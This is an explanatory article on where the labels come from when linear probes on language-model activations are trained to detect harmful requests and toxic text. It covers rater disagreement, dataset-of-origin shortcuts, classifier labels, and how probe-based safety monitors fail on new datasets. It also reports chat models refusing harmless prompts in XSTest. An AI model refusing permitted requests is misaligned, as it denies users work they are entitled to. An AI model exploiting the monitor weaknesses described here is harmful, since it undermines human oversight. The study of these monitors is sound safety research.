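# Where the labels come from when probes are trained to detect harmfulness and toxicity in language models

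## What a probe is and what its labels do

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. As it processes a text, it computes large arrays of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the language model itself unchanged. Early researchers used probes to study grammar in language models, and probes are now also used as safety tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, a method Google DeepMind has used in user-facing versions of Gemini. The main attraction of probes is their low cost, since a deployed model computes its activations anyway and a probe adds almost no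 expense. The best probes in the paper made about as few errors as a separate language model that did the same job at over 10,000 times the cost.

Training a probe requires examples that are already labeled. For harmfulness and toxicity, the labels come from human raters, other software (text classifiers or language models acting as judges), or the probed model's own refusals. The source of the labels determines much of what researchers can conclude from the probe.

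### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer computes two updates for a token and adds them to its vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP works on the token's vector alone. For a given token at layer l:

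h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it is what most probes take as input.

There is one such vector for every token at every layer, so anyone who trains a probe has to choose which vectors to use. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can carry information about the whole text. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mostly used the last token at the last layer. The common alternative is to average over several tokens. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) averaged over all tokens and trained a probe at every layer, whereas *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averaged over the last eight tokens and used the training data to choose the layer.

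The choice of token position can change what a probe finds. Chat models wrap each user message in a template of fixed marker tokens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template, a few tokens later. In the three models tested, activations at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse.

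### The linear probe

The standard probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a learned weight, adds up the results together with an offset b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated probability that the text has the property. Training searches for the w and b that minimise a loss, which is large when p is far from the label. For a yes-or-no answer, the user also needs a threshold. The default is p = 0.5, where w·h + b equals zero. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it, so, as Tsatsos points out, a change in h at right angles to w doesn't change the score.

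A simpler method skips the optimisation. Average the activations of the positive examples to get μ⁺, average those of the negative examples to get μ⁻, and use the difference θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ as the direction. The score is then θ·h. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a reason to prefer this difference-in-means direction when the aim is to understand the model. Suppose truth lies along one direction in the activations, and some unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression will tilt w to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. The tilt helps classification, but w no longer points along the truth direction. The difference in means does not tilt in this way. On datasets of true and false statements the two methods classified about equally well, and the difference-in-means directions had more effect on the models' outputs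 when Marks and Tegmark intervened on them. (Their models were from the LLaMA-2 family, so the comparison is an old one.)

The argument holds only if the unrelated feature varies independently of the labels. If the examples marked harmful also contain more violent words, then μ⁺ − μ⁻ will include a component along the direction that encodes violent words, and averaging over more examples will not remove it.

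### The two jobs of a label

During training, labels determine what a probe learns to predict, either through the loss or by sorting activations into the two groups that are averaged. During testing, the probe's predictions count as correct if they match the labels. The same labeller usually supplies both sets of labels.

Zhao and colleagues use a version of the question "how do I kill the lights in my room?" A person would call it harmless, but a text classifier that is sensitive to single words may flag it because of "kill", and a cautious chat model may refuse to answer. If a probe outputs "harmless", that counts as correct when the label came from the person and as an error when it came from a classifier that flagged the question. Tsatsos accepts that conclusions about one test set, whose labels came from a benchmark's moderation step, are conclusions about those labels.

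Four measures recur in this literature, and all of them compare the probe's output with the labels:

- Accuracy is the share of items on which the probe's answer matches the label.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that the labels mark positive) and recall (the share of positive items that the probe flags).
- AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
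- Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely predicted scores follow labelled scores along a straight line, and suits labels that come in degrees.

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can stay high even when the threshold chosen for a probe no longer works well. One of the probes that Tsatsos trained on Qwen2.5-32B had a respectable AUC of 0.84 on a new set of prompts, but the threshold that had caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the old set caught only 34% of those in the new one.

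### Toxicity, harmfulness and refusal

Waldis and colleagues, following earlier work, define toxic text as text that is very likely to make people leave a discussion, including insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks. Here, a request or response is harmful if it could help cause harm, whatever its tone. Refusal is a model's act of declining a request, and it can be full or partial. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) define full refusal as stating that the model will not answer, and partial refusal as mixing refusing with answering, for example by warning that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggesting ways to do it. Other studies use a cruder test and search the response for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

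Text can be harmful without being toxic, as in a polite request for working malware, or toxic without helping anyone build anything, as in a string of insults. Tone can be nearly useless as a guide to harm. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse as their test case partly because harmful requests there look very much like ordinary questions about defending a network.

Refusal doesn't always track harmfulness, because models refuse some harmless requests and comply with some harmful ones. XSTest consists of 250 safe prompts with alarming wording and 200 unsafe prompts written as contrasts to them. When Röttger and colleagues ran it in 2023, Meta's Llama 2 chat model with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, while a Mistral model without a safety prompt refused almost none of them and complied with even the most unsafe requests. Those models are long out of date,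 but the results show how much refusal can depend on the model rather than the request. Refusal can also change within one model. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the template tokens that normally follow the user's instruction, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%. The requests were just as harmful as before, but labels based on refusal would have changed for more than a third of them.

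### Three claims about what a model represents

A paper that reports a successful probe may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the label is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the model's activations on texts the probe was not trained on. A stronger claim is that the model represents the concept itself, such as harmfulness, and not just something that accompanies it in the data, such as violent vocabulary. The strongest is that the model uses this representation, so changing it would change what the model does.

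Probe accuracy alone can show only decodability, and even that requires a check on the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced such a check while probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags were unrelated to grammar, a probe could learn them only by memorising which word had which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on this control task, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden-layer probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Even high selectivity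 doesn't establish the stronger claims. If the examples labelled harmful all contain violent words, a probe that detects only those words will pass the check, because scrambling the labels breaks their link to the words as well as to harm. The check also can't show what the model uses, because it doesn't involve altering the model.

A control can instead test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all activations at the same position the same random label, because position alone partly predicted the outcome in its experiments. For harmful requests, the obvious shortcut is wording, and the usual check is to train a second classifier on the text alone.

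Wang and colleagues ran that check on probes for malicious requests. The probes' accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but simple word-count classifiers mostly exceeded 95% too. The probes did much worse on new datasets. One of them, on Gemma-3-27b, flagged none of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark but about a tenth of the benign instructions in another set, so a badly placed threshold cannot be the whole explanation. The team also rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones with the same sentence pattern, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these, and accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%.

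In those experiments the benign training examples were ordinary instructions and questions, so a probe could learn to predict the label from wording alone. Tsatsos instead trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words occur in both classes. The probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of prompt held out of training, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, their margin over the text-only classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but were benign. These probes probably detect something beyond vocabulary, but part of it seems to be how harmful a request sounds.

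Testing whether a model uses the information a probe detects requires changing the model's activations and checking whether its output changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. They then removed small groups of features and counted how often the model's True/False answers flipped. Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's own answer flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between the first two groups was smaller across five resamples of the data (10.5% against 5.9%), but the order was the same. A model can also use information that a probe barely recovers. In image models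 that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping some activations changed the model's prediction even though probes could recover little about the count from them. A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores something.

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test for harmfulness. They computed a difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless instructions, followed each instruction with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and added the direction to the model's activations. For harmless instructions, the answer began to flip from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding a direction computed from refusals generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the model uses the harmfulness direction when it answers such questions, but weaker evidence that the direction encodes only harmfulness. The two sets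 of instructions came from different public collections, and a direction that partly encoded "sounds dangerous" could plausibly push the answer the same way.

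## Labels from human raters

### From votes to a label

Most human labels for toxicity come from asking several people the same question about a text and combining their answers into one value. The best-known data come from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that works on online abuse. Its raters judge toxicity as defined earlier, roughly by whether a comment would make people leave a discussion.

Work on probes repeatedly uses two Jigsaw collections. The older one contains comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The public dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists further labels for severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) count 159,571 comments in this collection, of which 15,294 (9.6%) are toxic.

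The newer collection, Civil Comments, holds about two million comments that readers posted on some 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. The TensorFlow catalogue lists 1,804,874 comments for training and 97,320 each for validation and testing. The toxicity value for each comment is the share of raters who called it toxic. Raters did not see the comment that a reply was answering, except in a separate set of 9,969 comments. Without that context, raters can't tell whether a reply such as "Serves them right" is harmless or cruel.

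A share of 0.5 could come from two raters out of four or from fifty out of a hundred, which is much more evidence. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists a data field for the number of toxicity raters per comment, so a researcher can check how many raters each share is based on.

A probe that gives yes-or-no answers is trained on yes-or-no labels, so researchers apply a threshold, often 0.5, to the share of raters who called a comment toxic. If four of ten raters call one comment toxic and six of ten call another toxic, the shares are 0.4 and 0.6, and the labels are "non-toxic" and "toxic". During training, the first comment then counts the same as one that nobody found toxic, and the second counts the same as one that all ten did, although the two differ by only two votes.

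The label also depends on which raters happen to be chosen. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call the second comment toxic. A new panel of ten would still give it four or fewer toxic votes about 17% of the time, which would flip its label. If 40% would call the first comment toxic, a new panel would give it five or more toxic votes about 37% of the time, which would also flip its label if a tie counts as toxic. Larger panels make such flips less likely. With 100 raters, the second comment would fall below the cut only about 2% of the time.

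### Who the raters are

Adding raters does not help when the answer depends on who the raters are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing but no slurs. The raters then answered questionnaires about their attitudes.

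For the prejudiced posts, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave lower ratings of offensiveness, with a correlation of −0.513. Squaring the correlation gives 0.26, so this attitude accounts for about a quarter of the variation between raters. Ratings rose with the belief that hate speech does harm (0.451) and fell with support for unrestricted offensive speech (−0.394) and with conservative politics (−0.374). Race mattered less, with Black raters giving these posts an average of 3.85 and white raters 3.59 on a scale that went up to 5.

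The political pattern reversed for vulgar posts. Conservative raters found them somewhat more offensive (0.171), as did raters who valued tradition (0.252). The same people can therefore be lenient about prejudice and strict about profanity, so a panel cannot be described as simply strict or lenient. The links were much weaker for posts in African American English. Racist beliefs correlated at 0.089 with ratings of how racist those posts were, and no attitude correlated significantly with how offensive raters found them.

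Sap and colleagues then ran a second study that was closer to an ordinary labelling project, with 173 raters, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive. This time, conservative raters also found the posts in African American English more offensive. Raters' race had no detectable effect on ratings of those posts in either study.

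These studies asked people for their own reactions. Many labelling projects instead give raters a detailed definition, and some have deliberately recruited people with liberal views. Sap and colleagues accept that either choice could reduce the variation, but point out that earlier researchers found bias against African American English in some of those datasets too.

The makeup of the rater pool can change a label. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of one group and 70% of another would call a comment toxic. If the first group supplies 60% of the raters, the expected share of "toxic" ratings is 0.46 and the label will usually be "non-toxic", but if the second group supplies 60%, the expected share is 0.54 and the label will usually be "toxic". Adding more raters in the same proportions would not remove this difference, because the two panels reflect the opinions of different populations.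 Researchers have some data for studying this effect in Jigsaw's dataset. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, a later release added the individual ratings of almost 9,000 people.

*Toxicity Inspector* (Althunayan, Bahlas and colleagues, 2023) reports average correction rates of about 14% for English and 18% for Arabic after an evaluator reviewed majority-vote labels in a hate-speech dataset. The demonstration was small, and the evaluator could see which words a classifier had relied on most, which may have influenced the corrections.

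### How accurate a probe can be

If labels would change from one panel to the next, no probe can match all of them. Let q be the probability that a new panel would label a given comment toxic. The best possible strategy is to give the likelier answer every time, so the highest expected accuracy is:

ceiling = average of max(q, 1 − q) over all comments

For the comment that 40% of people find toxic, q is about 0.37 and the ceiling is 63%. For the comment that 60% find toxic, q is about 0.83 and the ceiling is 83%. Even a probe that predicted the underlying shares perfectly could not exceed these ceilings.

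The ceiling can still be high over a whole dataset, because most comments are not close calls. Suppose every panel would agree on nine comments in ten, and the tenth is equally likely to be either of the two kinds above. The ceiling is then about 97%. A probe with 94% accuracy would be close to that ceiling overall, and most of its unavoidable errors would be on disputed comments. Readers can't see this from a single accuracy figure, so it would help if papers reported accuracy separately for comments with shares near 0.5.

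Measures of agreement between raters can make agreement look much worse than these numbers do. In a blog post about ratings of Wikipedia comments, Rob (2017) cites a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 and calls it good agreement for such a task. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Chance agreement is high when toxic comments are rare. If a tenth of all ratings are "toxic", two people who answer at random in those proportions will agree 82% of the time, and an alpha of 0.45 corresponds to about 90% agreement. A probe can also agree with the majority more often than a typical rater does, because it learns from many panels and the quirks of individual raters partly cancel out.

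The ceiling on probe accuracy accounts only for the unpredictable part of rater disagreement. If a panel consistently labels text in a dialect as toxic, those labels are predictable, and a probe gains accuracy by reproducing the bias. A researcher needs labels from people outside the panel to find this bias.

### Probes trained on Jigsaw's labels

Much of the later work followed the method of Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a linear probe on GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, using last-layer activations averaged over all tokens. The probe reached 94% accuracy on the held-out tenth of the comments. Lee and colleagues report 561,808 comments in their Jigsaw data, about three and a half times as many as Cho and colleagues report for a dataset with the same name, so the two teams may have used different versions.

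Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used the same method on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and also put the number of comments at 561,808. Validation accuracy was 95.6% for GPT-2 medium, 92.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1% for Gemma-2-2B and 91.0% for Mistral-7B. The two largest models scored lowest, which is one reason not to treat probe accuracy as a measure of how well a model understands toxicity.

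Accuracy is also a poor measure here because most of the comments are non-toxic. In the version of the data that Cho and colleagues describe, the non-toxic share is 90.4%, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would be right that often. Their single toxicity probe, on GPT-2 large, scored 91%. If the validation comments had the same mix as the full set, the probe was barely more accurate than that program. AUC or F1 would have been far more informative.

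The better evidence comes from what these teams did with the probe's vector. Lee and colleagues used it to search the model's weights. The output of an MLP layer is a sum of fixed vectors, called value vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

GPT-2 medium has about 98,000 value vectors, 4,096 in each of its 24 layers. Adding a value vector to the residual stream makes some tokens more likely to come next and others less likely. Lee and colleagues ranked the value vectors by how closely their direction matched the probe's and kept the top 128. Some of the highest-ranked vectors promoted swear words, another promoted insults such as "delusional" and "hypocritical", and another promoted sexual terms.

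They then had GPT-2 continue 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, while subtracting a scaled copy of the probe's vector from the last layer. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting one of the value vectors instead lowered it to 0.305. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.6, so the model was still producing sensible language.

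Lee and colleagues also used the probe to study direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that makes preferred texts more likely and rejected texts less likely. They steered GPT-2 with the probe to generate toxic text, which became the rejected half of 24,576 training pairs. After DPO, the toxicity score was 0.208, yet the toxic value vectors had hardly changed. The model activated these vectors less strongly, and Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had taught it to bypass them.

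Yang and colleagues tested how much of DPO's effect came from the neurons most aligned with the probe. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most aligned neurons to their values after DPO, changing nothing else. This reproduced only about 2.5% of DPO's reduction in toxicity for Gemma, 3% for Llama, 17% for Mistral and 24% for GPT-2. They then changed all the neurons whose contribution along the probe's direction had fallen during DPO, including many whose value vectors pointed away from it. This reduced toxicity by more than DPO had in GPT-2 and Mistral, and by slightly less in Llama and Gemma. The probe's direction was useful for describing what DPO did, but most of the change took place outside the 256 neurons closest to it.

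The mix of labels also affects which direction a probe finds. The Wikipedia data that Cho and colleagues used contain 8,449 obscene comments and 7,877 insults but only 478 threats, and the tokens closest to the single probe's vector were all profanity or insults. When they trained a separate vector for each category, the threat vector was closest to words such as "murdering". The obscenity vector was much more similar to the insult vector (a cosine similarity of 0.76, where 1 means the same direction) than to the threat vector (0.18). Steering with the category vectors reduced GPT-2 large's toxicity score to 0.089, compared with 0.224 for the single vector and 0.415 with no steering. Some of that gain may come from the method's other change, adjusting the steering strength at every token.

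### Raters' judgements and the model's own distinctions

A sceptic can accept these accuracy figures and still doubt that the model itself represents toxicity. The raters supply the concept, and training finds the combination of features that best predicts their labels. A model might encode profanity, anger and mentions of minorities separately, with no feature for toxicity. A probe would then combine those features to predict what raters would say, and its accuracy would reflect the raters' judgments and the information in the activations, even if the model doesn't distinguish toxic text from other text.

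The best evidence that the raters' votes picked out features the model uses when it writes is that the probe's vector works on things the raters never judged. Raters voted on comments that people had written. The value vectors that Lee and colleagues found are part of GPT-2's weights, which had formed before anyone trained the probe, and subtracting the probe's vector changed the text that GPT-2 wrote next. Yang and colleagues saw the same effect in all four of their models, with toxicity scores falling by between 31% and 47%. If the votes had picked out a mixture of features that played no part in the model's writing, removing it should have done little to toxicity in particular.

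This reply has some merit, but the measurements are less independent than they look. Lee and colleagues scored the generated text with Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, and Yang and colleagues used Detoxify, another classifier trained on Jigsaw data. A direction that reflects the habits of Jigsaw's raters could therefore do well on both tests. The vectors are also strongly associated with swearing, so a model with a profanity direction but no broader representation of toxicity could plausibly produce most of these results. Lee and colleagues' main comparison also doesn't include a random vector that disturbs the model to the same degree, which would have shown how much of the drop in toxicity was specific to the probe's direction.

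In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the labels fixed and changed the model. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on the same filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then trained a probe on every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) to predict human toxicity labels for 8,960 texts from the ToxiGen dataset. Average accuracy was higher in the model whose training data included 25% 4chan text than in the model with none. The difference was small but statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points; p = 0.0002). The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with notably high accuracy.

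The labels were identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the models. Li and colleagues also trained probes on Jigsaw's labels and looked at the 50 tokens closest to the best probe's direction. About 6 were toxic for the model trained without 4chan text, and about 11 for the model trained with it. When they steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained on none, although they were more toxic without steering.

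Li and colleagues conclude that exposure to toxic text gives a model a better linear representation of toxicity. That seems likely, though the model with the most 4chan text had also trained on more text in total (25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion), which could account for part of the gain. The result is evidence against the idea that a probe's accuracy comes entirely from the probe's own training. It doesn't show whether the model's representation separates toxic from non-toxic text where the raters would. The gain of about one point also suggests that most of a probe's accuracy comes from features that a model learns even from filtered text.

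### Labels given to whole collections

In research on harmful requests, raters often don't vote on individual prompts. Instead, a researcher takes one collection that its creators wrote to be harmful and another made up of ordinary requests, and labels every prompt in the first "harmful" and every prompt in the second "harmless". The human judgement is therefore about each collection as a whole. These dataset-of-origin labels take almost no work to produce, and for a carefully written collection most of them will be right.

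When harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, anything that identifies the collection also predicts the label. Collections differ in length, formatting, topic and style, and a probe can use any of these differences. In the extreme case, a probe learns only to recognise the collection and nothing about harm, yet still scores almost perfectly on held-out prompts from the same collections.

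In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. "Malicious" covered harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training), attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as emails. Six datasets were entirely malicious and five were entirely benign, including a set of 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron.

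Fomin first tested linear probes in the usual way, with training and test texts from the same datasets. He then left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on all the others, and tested on the one left out. This table gives the AUC for the best layer of each model:

| Model | Same datasets in training and test | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
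| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models score almost the same on the usual test. When whole datasets are held out, AUC drops by about 8 to 17 points, and the two smaller models score well below the other two.

Results varied widely between individual datasets, which the averages don't show. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset when it had trained without them, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails as malicious. It detected 98.9% of the prompt injections in InjecAgent, whereas the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of them.

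Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset each text came from. Using Llama's activations, it was right 89.1% of the time, whereas always guessing the largest dataset would have been right only about 14% of the time. He then removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset and repeated the held-out test. The probes' average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy should have risen if the 16 directions had carried only irrelevant information, so some of what marks a text's source seems to overlap with what marks it as malicious.

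Fomin's results do not support attributing the whole gap to dataset-of-origin labels. Gaps also appeared on datasets that contain both malicious and benign texts, where the source does not reveal the label. For one such dataset, half malicious and half benign, accuracy was 94.5% on its own test set when the probe had trained on that source and 69.1% when it had not. Fomin also removed 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts, which changed AUC by only 0.1 points, and he does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

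At least two other things probably contribute to the gap. Leaving out a dataset can mean leaving out a whole type of attack, so the probe is tested on something its labels never covered. The AUC for held-out datasets also pools scores from many separately trained probes, and if one probe consistently gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own texts well. The gap therefore measures how much the usual test overstates performance on new data, and only part of it can come from labelling whole collections at once.

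Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples and penalising features that reveal the dataset. They changed average performance by anywhere from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, and none came close to removing the gap. A high score on prompts from collections used in training is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found harmfulness, and researchers who rely on dataset-of-origin labels need to test on other collections.

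## Labels from toxicity classifiers such as Perspective API and Detoxify

Language models can write thousands of texts an hour, faster than human raters can label them, so many researchers use a text classifier trained on earlier human ratings. The two best-known toxicity classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, were both trained on comments that people had rated. Each label they produce is therefore an estimate of how raters would have judged a text that, in most cases, no rater has seen.

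### How Perspective was built

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free online service that scores text from 0 to 1. The main score is for toxicity, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit content. The service covers 18 languages.

According to a copy of its documentation on the website modsys, Jigsaw trained each model on millions of comments from forums including Wikipedia and The New York Times, and 3 to 10 crowdsourced raters judged each comment. For languages with less forum data, Jigsaw used machine translations of English comments that already had labels, so some labels in those languages record how people reacted to the English original.

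*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version built by Jigsaw and Google. The model reads text as raw bytes, so it needs no fixed vocabulary and can cope with misspellings and emojis. The team first trained it to fill in short stretches of hidden text, using equal parts general web text and a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then trained it on 38 million records, heavily skewed towards English, that people had labelled for toxicity. A small set of layers at the end of the network turns the model's internal vector for the text into a score, and training pushes that score towards the human label. These layers resemble a probe, except that training also changes the rest of the network.

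### What a score means

Jigsaw describes the score as a probability. Its documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives the example that the comment "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. On this reading, the score predicts the share of raters who would call a comment toxic, which is also what Civil Comments records.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute this reading. They reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and argue that its scores don't correspond to rater agreement, to severity or to how common toxicity is. One reason is that Jigsaw's technical documentation from 2017 describes scores normalised on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose a score s is the correct probability of toxicity in such a dataset. In a collection where the toxic share is π, the probability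 becomes:

p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

If a tenth of the comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.8 has only a 0.31 probability of being toxic, although the score looks like a probability of 0.8. This is a rough estimate because the calculation treats every comment as either toxic or non-toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues also found that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity is narrower than its rating instructions. The definition describes a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions let raters call a comment toxic if either part applied. The scores may therefore measure plain rudeness more than the definition suggests.

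Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its published documentation. If a probe averages activations over a whole page, the page's label may reflect only the opening paragraph.

### Detoxify

Detoxify is an open-source classifier from the company Unitary that covers seven languages. Its training data come from three public machine-learning competitions that Jigsaw ran on Kaggle. Lees and colleagues describe how Jigsaw supplied only English training comments for the 2020 competition but tested entries on six other languages. Many participants translated the English comments to get more training data.

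Researchers can run Detoxify on their own computers and keep using the same version, neither of which Perspective allows. But it isn't an independent check on Perspective, because it learned Jigsaw's concept of toxicity from Jigsaw's labels. Its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Wehner and Fritz used Detoxify to label probe training data, and Yang and colleagues used it to measure the toxicity of generated text.

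### From score to label

To label a text, a researcher runs the classifier on it and gets a score. The score itself can be the label, in which case the probe learns to predict a number. For a yes-or-no label, the researcher applies a threshold, as with raters' votes. A text that scores 0.6 is labeled toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, a starting point suggested for Detoxify in a GitHub reply. According to Hartmann and colleagues, papers often don't report the threshold they used.

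Classifier labels are more consistent than human ones because a given version of a classifier always gives the same text the same score. Rater disagreement therefore doesn't limit a probe's accuracy, and the probe could in principle match every label, even on comments that people would disagree about. As a result, 95% accuracy is often easier to reach on classifier labels than on human labels.

Classifiers are attractive mainly because they are cheap and fast. Some studies ask a model for 25 continuations of each of about 22,000 prompts, or about 550,000 new texts per model. Collecting three human ratings for each would take 1.65 million ratings. Perspective was free and took about a tenth of a second per text, so it could score them all one at a time in about 15 hours, if the user's quota allowed it. Because the model writes new texts for each study, no existing set of human ratings can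 cover them.

### What Aligned Probing measured

Waldis and colleagues used Perspective for all the labels in *Aligned Probing*. Their texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Its creators split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation and scored both with Perspective. Waldis and colleagues reduced the dataset to about 22,000 items and checked that the scores did not differ significantly from those in the full set. They studied more than 20 models from the OLMo, Llama, Mistral and Aya families, counting several training checkpoints of OLMo separately.

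For each prompt, the study sampled 25 continuations from the model and used Perspective to score them on six attributes: general toxicity, profanity, insult, sexually explicit content, identity attack and threat. Linear probes were trained to predict the raw scores, without a threshold, from activations averaged over either the prompt or the continuation. They were evaluated by the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual scores. The study had four scenarios, and the correlations below are peaks across layers, averaged over the six attributes and six pre-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

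| Scenario | Activations taken from | Score to predict | Peak correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.83 |
| Forward | Continuation | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.73 |
| Output | Continuation | Toxicity of the continuation | 0.72 |
| Backward | Prompt | Highest toxicity among the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.83 means the predictions account for roughly 69% of the variation in Perspective's scores, and 0.67 means about 45%. The Forward result shows that a probe can still decode the prompt's toxicity while the model writes its continuation. The Backward result shows that a probe can partly predict how toxic the continuations will be before the model has written any. Some of the Backward probe's accuracy probably comes from the prompt's own toxicity, because more toxic prompts tended to produce more toxic continuations.

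Waldis and colleagues conclude that models encode more about the toxicity of their input than of their output. The Backward result is weak evidence for this because its label is the highest score in a random sample of 25 continuations. Another sample would have given a somewhat different label, so even a perfect probe would fall short of 1. The gap between Input and Output doesn't have this problem, because in both cases the label is the score of text the model has processed.

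### Strong signals in the lower layers

The correlations peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, trained their toxicity probe on the last layer of GPT-2. Waldis and colleagues suggest that lower layers compute rich information about the text, some of which is lost when upper layers use it to choose words.

A simpler explanation may be that much of Perspective's score is predictable from vocabulary, which is easiest to read in the lower layers. In the first layers, a token's vector still mostly reflects the token itself, so the average over all tokens is close to a tally of the words in the text. A linear probe on that average could act much like a classifier based on word counts. This could explain why the probes did about as well at layer 1 as at layer 23.

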